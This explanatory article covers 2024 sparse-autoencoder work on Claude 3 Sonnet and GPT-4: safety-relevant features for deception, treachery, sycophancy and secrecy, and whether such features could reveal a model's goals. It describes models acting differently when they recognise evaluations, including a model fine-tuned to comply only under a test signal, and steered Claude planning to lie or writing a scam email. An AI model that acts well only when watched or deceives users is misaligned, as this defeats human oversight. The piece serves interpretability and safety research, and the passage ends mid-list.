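# Safety-relevant features found in language models in 2024, and whether they showed that a model's goals could be read

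## How dictionary learning splits a model's activity into features

Dictionary learning describes a neural network's internal activity as a sum of a few parts, each drawn from a long learned list. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) reported that the method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial language model from Anthropic. In June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues) reported that it worked on OpenAI's GPT-4. Both groups obtained millions of parts, called "features" (or "latents" in OpenAI's papers), and people could label many of them in plain language. Some of the labels in Anthropic's collection named deception, power-seeking, bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The findings raised the hope that researchers might one day inspect a model's goals directly instead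 of guessing at them from its behavior.

### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

A goal here means an outcome that a model's behaviour serves to bring about across different situations. Developers mostly look for bad goals by giving the model prompts and scoring its answers. Suppose one model always answers honestly, while another answers honestly when the prompt looks like a test and otherwise writes whatever serves another goal. Scoring can't distinguish the two models on any test the second one recognises, because they give the same answers.

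*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that, given some assumptions about how flexible a model is, a test protocol can't verify how the model behaves in all circumstances if its behaviour can depend on a signal that carries any information about whether it is being tested. A protocol verifies a complete hypothesis about the model's behaviour only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same distribution of results, and under these conditions such rivals exist. A pass therefore narrows the candidates to hypotheses in which the model behaves well under test, but these may differ on how it behaves elsewhere. As an example, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when the same intent came without the signal.

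The theorem does not imply that any deployed model has a hidden goal. Santos-Grueiro says tests remain useful because they can expose failures and bound behaviour within the tested range, but he concludes that singling out one hypothesis would require information beyond inputs and outputs.

The worry has become more practical since 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the year's main developments that models more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements that found internal representations consistent with recognising an evaluation in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. Still, those percentages came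 from looking inside a model, and according to the theorem, behavioural evidence cannot replace evidence of that kind.

### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

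The activations that matter most for the 2024 work are in the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's starting representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream works as a shared channel between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but this is few compared with the number of neurons, the simple units that do much of a layer's computing. Each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers up to that point outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

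There is no reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to have a meaning of its own, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and have a model that behaves identically with different individual numbers. Neurons are more promising, since each applies its own threshold, and some do respond to one recognisable thing, though many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for lay readers, compares them to letters of the alphabet, which mostly mean nothing until they are combined.

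The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that if there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons must serve several concepts. The overlap is tolerable because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n.

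Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

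In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A threshold can filter out a false reading of that size if only one feature is active, but when several are active together, their interference adds up. Superposition therefore suits rare concepts, which are seldom active together. Most concepts are rare. Very few tokens, for example, relate to DNA or betrayal.

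Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition and found that the neurons stayed polysemantic. They illustrate why with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it produces the neuron that fires on two features.

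Elhage and colleagues did not know in 2022 how much of this applied to large models, writing that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In 2024 Templeton and colleagues called the theory useful in practice but added that it "still isn't that tested". They thought it plausible that some concepts occupy curved, many-dimensional regions instead of single directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

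If activations are sums of a few directions from a very large set, the task is to recover that set from the sums. This is called dictionary learning, and it was a standard problem in machine learning well before language models. It requires finding millions of unknown values from a few thousand known ones, which is possible only because nearly all of the unknown values are zero.

Both companies used an approximate method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a small two-layer network trained on activations collected from the language model. Bricken and colleagues had chosen it over stronger algorithms because it can handle billions of examples and is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers. A much stronger algorithm might find structure that is present in the activations but that the model cannot use.

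In Templeton and colleagues' version, the input is an activation **x**, a list of D numbers from the residual stream, which they first rescale so that its squared length averages D. The encoder computes a strength for each of F features, where F is far larger than D:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature i, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a learned list of D weights for that feature. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products. The learned offset $c_i$ acts as a threshold, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The output is the sparse code, a list of F strengths that are almost all zero. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

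The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

The left-hand side is the rebuilt activation. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a list of D numbers giving the direction of feature i, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant starting point. The F directions are the dictionary. "The deception feature" refers to one of these directions, together with the strength the encoder assigns to it on each token.

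Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \Big[\, |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + f_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + f_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big) \Big]$$

The average runs over all the training activations, and the upright bars stand for the length of an arrow. The first term, the squared reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features, so minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error, and Templeton and colleagues used 5. They multiply each strength by the length of its direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every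 direction, while rebuilding exactly the same activation.

An example with two dimensions and three features shows the penalty's effect. Let the feature directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1, and let the activation be (3, 4). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second rebuild the activation, and so do five units of the third, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both reconstructions have zero error, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so using the single feature gives the lower loss.

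Suppose the first direction stood for French text, the second for law, and the third for French law. On a passage of French law, only the third feature would be active, and the other two would be at zero. The model may handle the passage that way, or its later layers may use Frenchness and legality separately. The loss is the same in either case because it depends only on the activation, not on what the model does with it afterwards. The loss also doesn't measure meaning. People, or another language model, label the features later by looking at the text on which each one is active.

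### OpenAI's version

The L1 penalty also pushes feature strengths below their correct values, as the same example shows. If only the third feature is active, at strength a, the loss is (5 − a)² + λa. With λ = 1, this is smallest at a = 4.5 instead of the correct value of 5, because lowering a from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error but takes 0.5 off the penalty. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believed that it significantly harmed their results.

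Gao and colleagues avoided it with a rule called TopK, which they took from earlier work on autoencoders. The encoder scores every feature, keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. This guarantees sparsity, so they dropped the penalty and used only the squared reconstruction error as the loss. If the encoder's weights equal the dictionary directions, the activation (3, 4) scores 3, 4 and 5 on the three features. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the 5, and the reconstruction is exact.

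TopK also removes the need to tune λ and eliminates many weak, spurious activations. Gao and colleagues found that it gave better reconstructions than the ReLU version at equal sparsity, and that the gap grew with dictionary size. However, k is the same for every token, regardless of how complex the text is at that point.

### Probes, steering, and the step to large models

A linear probe is a direction in a model's activations that researchers fit to labelled examples, such as true and false statements, to detect a property they chose in advance. Dictionary learning instead returns a long list of directions, and researchers then have to work out what each one responds to.

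Steering, or "clamping", means holding a feature at a chosen value while the model runs and watching how the output changes. It tests whether the feature affects what the model writes, which researchers cannot tell from the feature's pattern of activity alone.

Anthropic's first full demonstration, in October 2023, used a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, about the simplest that still had the problem. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations of those neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied one set of 4,096 closely. One feature in that set responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded similarly. A human judge, not told which were which, also rated the features much easier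 to interpret than the neurons. In its public announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic said it hoped to monitor and steer models from the inside, and called the next main obstacle "engineering rather than science". A one-layer model was weak evidence for that, and the main doubt at the time was whether the method would work on a large model. By June 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had both applied it to large models, using activations from the residual stream instead of neurons. Anthropic sampled the stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet and trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features, while OpenAI sampled it five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and trained dictionaries of up to 16 million.

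## What was found in Claude 3 Sonnet and in GPT-4

Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet on its website on 21 May 2024 and posted it to arXiv, a public server for research papers, in May 2026. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-4 on 6 June 2024. Only Anthropic reported features for sycophancy, manipulation or treachery, and most of the text that activates those features has nothing to do with AI.

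### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using at the time, which had been fine-tuned from a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size.

Anthropic's researchers studied the residual stream at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Working with the residual stream took less compute than working with the more numerous neurons. It also eased a problem they call cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. By the midpoint, the stream has combined the pieces from earlier layers, but it lacks those that later layers add.

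The three dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. The computing power needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of computing power, more features means fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues did smaller training runs to find the best split. As computing power increased, the loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to decide how long to train the largest dictionary.

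Many of the features were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as not being active once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The "34 million features" reported in headlines therefore included only about 12 million live ones. The largest dictionary is eight times the size of the middle one but has only a little over four times as many live features.

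A larger dictionary also splits concepts into more specific features. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Some subjects appear only in the larger dictionaries. The middle and largest had a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, while the smallest had nothing similar there. The concepts that dictionary learning finds therefore depend partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

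The activations came from text similar to part of Claude's original training data, with no images and no conversations in the format Claude uses with customers. Many features still responded to images, and some responded to the same subject in several languages. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages, with any English removed. In every language, the dictionary's Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature.

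### How the researchers searched millions of features

Twelve million features are too many for anyone to read through, so Templeton and colleagues mostly started with a concept and searched for features that matched it. Short labels written by a language model sped up the search.

The simplest way to find a feature for a concept was to write one prompt about the concept and see which features were most active on a chosen word. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. All five are relevant, but they represent different things, so a person has to choose the one that best fits the concept.

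The features most active on a prompt often had to do with punctuation, syntax or some incidental word. Templeton and colleagues therefore wrote several prompts on one theme and kept only the features that were active on all of them. They also discarded any feature that was active on "negative" prompts, which were similar but lacked the concept. The negative for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was a picture of the singer Taylor Swift, and the negative for questions to the model about itself was a question about the weather. Sometimes they had Claude write the prompts, and in one case they asked it for examples of AIs pretending to be good. For insecure code, they also fitted a simple classifier to a small set of safe and vulnerable programs, using the features' activity as its input.

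"Scaling Monosemanticity" used interesting features to find others that point in a similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and features for Yosemite and Lake Tahoe were farther away. Near a feature for inner conflict, one group of features was about balancing trade-offs, and an adjacent group was about opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for emotional struggle and guilt were some distance from both groups.

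These methods find features that are active when a concept is present. Attribution instead estimates how much each active feature contributes to a particular output. The researcher picks two possible next tokens, A and B, and takes the difference between the scores the model gives them. The attribution of feature i is

$$a_i = f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g})$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of the feature and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction, as before. The new quantity, $\mathbf{g}$, is the gradient: a list of numbers that gives how fast A's lead over B would change if one nudged each number in the residual stream. If a small push along a feature's direction raises the lead by 0.2 per unit, and the feature has strength 5, then its attribution is 1, meaning that A's lead would shrink by about 1 if the feature were switched off. This is only an estimate, because it assumes that the effect stays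 proportional all the way down to zero. The exact answer requires switching off each feature in turn and running the model again every time. In their case studies Templeton and colleagues did both, and the estimates and the measured effects had a correlation of 0.8.

Attribution identified important features that ranked low by activity. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Claude has to get from Bryant to his team, then to California and then to Sacramento. Features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers had the five largest effects on the answer, but the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. The ten features with the highest attributions included eight of the ten with the largest effects, while the ten most active features included three. Templeton and colleagues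 call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts attribution mostly identified features about the wording of the question or the answer.

They used the same technique on a refusal. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine and the reply began with "I", the feature that contributed most to the next word being "cannot" was one for harmful material in general. It was active on texts about drugs, stolen credit cards, violence and abuse. This result connects a feature to the model's next word, which a match between a prompt and a feature's label does not do.

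Templeton and colleagues found most of the catalogued features, though, by starting with a worrying concept and looking for a feature that matched it. This method can show that a dictionary contains such a feature, but not how often the feature is active when people use the model, or how prominent it is among the other 12 million. They were not surprised that these features existed, since the model had been trained on many stories about betrayal, yes-men and killer robots. They thought it more interesting that one could find such features at scale and intervene on them.

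### What the safety-relevant features respond to

For each feature in the catalogue, Templeton and colleagues printed a few short fragments chosen from the 20 texts that activated it most. The texts came from The Pile and Common Crawl, two large public collections. Many fragments read like film subtitles or posts on technology forums.

The sycophantic praise feature, which comes from the smallest dictionary, responds to flattery of powerful people. Its example texts include a toast to the Emperor Nero, a servant assuring his master that "your wisdom is unquestionable", and someone addressing a ruler as "your Czarness". The catalogue lists two other features under sycophancy. One responds to empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind, such as two people discovering that they are both orphans or both wear braces. The other responds to sarcastic praise, such as a forum user telling another that his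 massive intellect is wasted there. Sycophancy in a language model usually means subtler behavior, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and none of the printed examples looks like that.

Templeton and colleagues describe one of the bias features as awareness of gender bias in professions. It is active on text saying, for example, that female nurses outnumber male nurses by about ten to one, that most schoolteachers are women while most professors are men, or that over 90% of dental hygienists are female. People can make these statements to criticise a stereotype or to report a statistic, so activity in this feature doesn't mean the text is biased. Other features respond to slurs, racism and hatred, but the paper's main text leaves out examples of these because they are so offensive.

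The five features most relevant to the question of goals are grouped under a heading that names deception, power-seeking and manipulation, but none is itself labelled "deception" or "power-seeking". This is easy to miss because the abstract of Templeton and colleagues' 2026 version refers to features "representing deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, and bias".

The feature for secrecy or discreetness activates on a mention of a black-ops team, a suggestion that someone could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym, and a complaint that governments can compel companies by secret court order. The examples for the influence and manipulation feature are much milder than its name suggests. They include advice on staying visible to your boss while working from home, a plan to regain a bureau chief's favor by throwing a party, and the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach.

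In the AI safety literature, a "treacherous turn" is when an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to get away with it. The feature that Templeton and colleagues gave this name responds to text about a company that changes the terms after an acquisition, a platform that brings in advertisements once it dominates its market, a prosecutor who breaks his word as soon as the accused has confessed, and a speaker who worries that a woman will abandon him as soon as things go her way. The feature for biding time and hiding strength responds mostly to stories of war and revenge, in which a man keeps quiet for nearly ten years, an army is too weak to answer a humiliation, or characters wait for the right moment to strike back.

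The catalogue prints 25 fragments for the five features. Only five are plainly about AI, and all of them belong to the feature for self-improving AI. They are mostly forum discussions of machines that could program themselves or design better successors. The other 20 concern characters in drama, companies, officials, and people who want to impress someone.

The printed examples do not show that the treacherous-turn feature ignores AI. Public text contains far more human intrigue than AI intrigue, and the collections that supplied the examples contained none of Claude's conversations with users, so the examples could hardly have shown the feature active in one. Other features in the catalogue also seem to respond to much more than their most typical examples suggest. A feature for security flaws in code is active on pictures of people getting past physical security measures, and a feature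 for software backdoors is active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery concealing a USB drive.

The more natural reading is that the "treacherous turn" feature represents a general concept of gaining someone's trust, benefiting from it and then breaking it. Examples would include an AI that betrays its developers and a company that spoils its own website. If so, the feature might well be active when a model considers betraying someone, but it would also be active when a user asks for help with a revenge drama or complains about a social network. Someone monitoring the feature would have to tell these cases apart by other means.

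The rest of the catalogue deals with misuse more than with a model's aims. Besides the code features, it includes one for the development of biological weapons and one for scam emails. The example texts for the biological weapons feature discuss how pathogens could be made more harmful or harder to detect. Some of the scam examples are parodies, such as a forum post in the voice of a bitcoin millionaire addressing "Dear Sir/Madam". Templeton and colleagues also steered many of these features and found that the model's output usually shifted toward what the label described. For example, when they set the secrecy feature to five times its highest normal value, Claude planned to lie to the user.

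### What OpenAI reported about GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. They chose a layer near the end of the model because they expected it to contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next word.

The OpenAI team's main contribution was a better way to train large dictionaries. Dead latents had been a serious obstacle, and they found that without countermeasures up to 90% of a dictionary could be dead. At the start of training, they set each latent's encoder weights to match its dictionary direction, so that it detects the same pattern it writes. They also added a small term to the loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed, which helps bring them back into use. In the GPT-4 dictionary only 7% were dead, by the same 10-million-token test that Templeton and colleagues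 had applied. That leaves roughly 15 million working features, compared with 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary, which is twice as large overall.

Gao and colleagues also wanted to measure a dictionary's quality without relying on a few attractive examples. One of their tests used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks for which they expected a good dictionary to have a matching feature. For each task, they measured how well the single best latent predicted the answer. Scores on the GPT-4 dictionaries improved as training went on, even though the training did not involve the tasks.

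All of this work used passages of 64 tokens, perhaps 50 words of English. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. It is also short for studying anything like deception, which often depends on what someone said much earlier.

Their paper contains only a few remarks about what individual GPT-4 features respond to. The features tended to be more complex than those in smaller models, and some were active on one concept in several languages or on technical ideas such as algebraic rings, a structure in abstract mathematics. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), describes a feature for things, especially humans, being flawed. The text fragments shown for it include a parent reassuring a toddler that everyone has bad days, a programmer saying that every real system has warts, and a writer lamenting the corruption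 of churches. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts* also listed features for price increases and for the logs that machine-learning programs produce during training, and Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* mentioned one for rhetorical questions.

None of these concerns deception, sycophancy or power-seeking, and Gao and colleagues report no such feature in GPT-4. Their paper does use the phrase "safety relevant latents", but about GPT-2 small, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used a dictionary of 131,072 latents for it, wrote a prompt by hand, chose some next words to count as positive and others as negative, and ranked the latents by attribution, a method they credit partly to Templeton and colleagues. They quickly found latents for profanity and for child sexual content. When they forced the profanity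 latent to negative values, GPT-2 swore much less, though it still repeated some of the profanity in its prompt.

Profanity and child sexual content are properties of text, and a company might want to detect them to filter a model's output. They have no particular bearing on what a model is trying to achieve. So even if OpenAI had found the same two latents in GPT-4, they would not have been counterparts to Anthropic's features for treachery or biding time.

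GPT-4 may still have features of that kind. Gao and colleagues described only a few latents out of millions, and they did not report a systematic search for dangerous concepts like the one Anthropic carried out in Claude. OpenAI released a viewer that displays the texts on which GPT-4's features are active. GPT-4 can write about betrayal, so its dictionary could include a feature for it. But the published safety-relevant features from 2024 that bear on a model's goals all come from Claude 3 Sonnet. The table gives GPT-2 small its own column to keep OpenAI's two sets of results separate.

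| | Anthropic: Claude 3 Sonnet | OpenAI: GPT-4 | OpenAI: GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 6 June 2024, in the same paper as GPT-4 |
| Layer | Residual stream, halfway through | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | Residual stream, three-quarters of the way through |
| Dictionary size | About 1, 4 and 34 million features; about 12 million in use in the largest | 16 million latents; about 15 million in use | 131,072 latents in the dictionary used for the safety search |
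| Training text | Text similar to part of Claude's original training data; no images or assistant conversations | 40 billion tokens, in 64-token passages | 64-token passages |
| Safety-relevant features reported | Sycophantic praise, bias, secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, biding time, self-improving AI, unsafe code, biological weapons, scam emails | None | Profanity, child sexual content |
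| What the researchers did with the features | Labelled them, printed example texts and steered many of them | Displayed the texts on which features are active | Found the two latents by attribution and clamped them |

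## The inference from features to readable goals, and who drew it

People drew three conclusions of different strength from the 2024 findings and often did not distinguish them. The weakest is that a large model contains features for harmful concepts and that researchers can find them at scale. A stronger conclusion is that developers could use these features to monitor or steer a model. The strongest is that someone could inspect a model's goals and verify that it is acting in good faith. By mid-2024 Anthropic had good evidence that the features exist and some evidence about steering. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed to have read a model's goal, though people at both companies hoped for something close to that.

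### The claim that the features exist

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported features for "deception and power seeking", among other worrying subjects, and wrote that these features influence the model's output in ways that fit their labels. Anthropic's accompanying announcement listed power-seeking, manipulation and secrecy under "potentially problematic AI behaviors". That wording goes further than the evidence, because most of the printed texts that activate these features describe scheming humans. Calling them features for AI behavior assumes that the model applies the same concepts to its own conduct. It may, but the example texts don't show whether it does.

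Templeton and colleagues had expected to find such features, given the stories in the training text. They added that all correspond to things models are already known to do, especially after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. They therefore thought the features' existence alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

The warning seems right, because a finding is evidence of danger only if it is more likely in a dangerous model than in a safe one. Any model that can follow the plot of a thriller needs some way to represent betrayal, so finding such a feature doesn't help distinguish a treacherous model from a harmless one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, thought the warning hardly needed stating, because a model with no concept of deception would be bad at predicting human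 text. Knowing when the features are active could help distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and Templeton and colleagues called for research on that. Their open questions included which features are active when someone asks Claude about its goals and values, and which are active in a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers have trained to behave well until it meets a trigger.

### The claim that developers could use the features

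Anthropic suggested that its techniques might help developers monitor AI systems for dangerous behavior such as deceiving the user, steer them toward better outcomes, or remove dangerous subject matter entirely. In June OpenAI said it hoped its features would be "practically useful for monitoring and steering language model behaviors" in the short term and planned to test this in its frontier models.

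Monitoring and steering need different evidence. In one of Anthropic's examples, a feature was active when Claude read a scam email. Claude normally refused to write an email requesting money, but when Anthropic forced the feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude wrote an urgent request for a million dollars. Anthropic took such results to show that features "causally shape the model's behavior", and they are direct evidence that steering can work.

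A monitor would have to rely on the feature's ordinary activity instead. Anthropic presumed that this feature normally helps Claude recognise scams and warn people. If so, an alarm attached to it would go off both when Claude was protecting a user and when it was helping to cheat someone. Developers would need to know how often each happens, and they cannot learn that by forcing the feature.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many plausibly could be. Anthropic also said that it still had to find the circuits these features belong to, the chains of connected features through which a model computes an answer.

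Chris Olah, who led the research, expressed his hopes as questions in posts that Mowshowitz collected. He asked whether monitoring or steering features could improve safety in deployment, whether features could provide a "test set" for safety, and whether they could support an "affirmative safety case", meaning a positive argument that a system is safe rather than a failure to find anything wrong.

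In machine learning, a test set is a batch of examples that developers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned the task or only the training examples. A test set for safety would show whether a model that looks safe in training will also be safe in use. Templeton and colleagues called this "one hope for interpretability" and noted that the analysis would have to hold up on inputs unlike those it was developed on. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the techniques "can provide" such a test set, but did not mention this condition.

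Most of the press coverage was about control. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that AI programs might some day be "much easier to understand and control", but noted that the method was costly and had covered only a small share of the model. VentureBeat called manipulating features "a little like AI mind control". Jacob Andreas of MIT told the *New York Times* that understanding models would let people "recognize when things are about to go wrong" and build better tools for controlling them. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* repeated his remark.

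Some of the excitement came from a demonstration in which Anthropic let the public talk, for a limited time, to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which made it bring up the bridge in almost every conversation. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that much of the hype came from people who had never seen steering before. He praised the size of the model and the abstractness of some of the features, but thought the work differed from earlier steering work only in degree. Another researcher, Stephen Casper, complained that Anthropic had not shown that its method beat existing tools at any practical task.

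### The claim that someone could read a model's goals

People hoped to read an AI's motives before the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Soon after Anthropic published its study of a one-layer model in 2023, Scott Alexander wrote in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that it would be good for safety to look inside an AI and see whether its algorithm was to do what people asked or something closer to "trick the humans".

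In 2024 the people closest to the research said similar things, with conditions. Templeton and colleagues hoped that in the long run people might "reliably know whether a model is being deceptive or lying to us". In a TIME article published within a month of the paper, Olah said that if researchers could really understand these systems, they might be able to say when models are safe and when they "just appear safe", but that "this would require a lot of progress".

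In the same article, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the interventions on features suggested to him that researchers were starting to make progress towards an X-ray or MRI of a model, which he likened to "scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone". A brain scan is useful because doctors know what its patterns mean when nobody is stimulating the brain. Amodei's comparison therefore depends on being able to interpret features without intervening on them, but the interventions he cited are mainly evidence about steering a model by changing its features.

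OpenAI hoped that interpretability would one day increase trust in powerful models by giving "strong assurances about their behavior". It did not mention goals, but assurances about untested situations would require knowing what causes a model's behavior, and a goal could be one of those causes.

On 4 June, two days before OpenAI's announcement, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the company's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on the future of AI. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, the chapter on aligning systems more capable than people, he wrote that access to AI systems' internal reasoning should help people detect whether those systems were deceiving them or conspiring against them. But he thought fully reverse-engineering superhuman systems might be intractable, and called the attempt an "ambitious moonshot for AI safety".

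Aschenbrenner wrote that sparse autoencoders "won't be enough on their own", partly because a superhuman model might use concepts people don't understand, and partly because many features could look like the "truth feature". One might track what the model knows, while others tracked what some human would think or what the model's human raters wanted to hear. These features mostly agree on easy questions, where people know the answer and reward it, but differ on the questions that matter most, where researchers have no correct labels to check against. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful about building an "AI lie detector", which would find the parts of a network that are active during lying without explaining the rest.

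Other people dropped the conditions. Mowshowitz recalled a widely shared post from October 2023 that declared the hard problem of interpretability solved and safe superintelligence certain. He also cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which claimed in written testimony to the House of Lords that recent advances "have resolved" the black-box problem. He called that claim a lie. He considered the Claude 3 Sonnet paper good news, but worried that it would encourage the same overconfidence, since safety requires much more than knowing about a number of features.

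The hope of reading a model's motives continued after the initial publicity. In November 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman introduced an interview with Olah by calling Olah's field a very promising approach to keeping future superintelligent systems safe. He gave the example, recorded in the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, of detecting from a model's activations that it was trying to deceive the person it was talking to.

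Amodei made the fullest case in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared testing for deception through behavior to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which can be informative but is obviously unreliable. By then many experiments had shown models lying under somewhat artificial conditions, but in his view nobody had evidence of a "general intent to lie and deceive" in order to gain power. He thought that seeing inside models could help a lot with this. A lasting intent of that kind would be a goal, so he came close to saying explicitly that goals could be read.

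Amodei described the long-run aim as a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive and seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He conceded that a "gap from abstract theory to practical value" remained. He wrote that even a complete and well-organised list of a model's concepts and circuits would leave open how to use it to reduce the risks.

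Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on trying to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model never puts into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior after it happens. One reason is that newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more.

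In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude recognised, but did not say, that it was being evaluated. The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases by independent methods. However, recognising a test is different from having a hidden goal, and an audit that finds some unspoken thoughts can't establish that there are no others.

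### The argument step by step

None of these people spelled out how one gets from features to goals. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Features mean what their labels say, and they affect the model's behavior.
2. When a deception feature is active, the model itself is deceiving someone, as opposed to reading or writing about deception.
3. A goal is the kind of thing that features can show.
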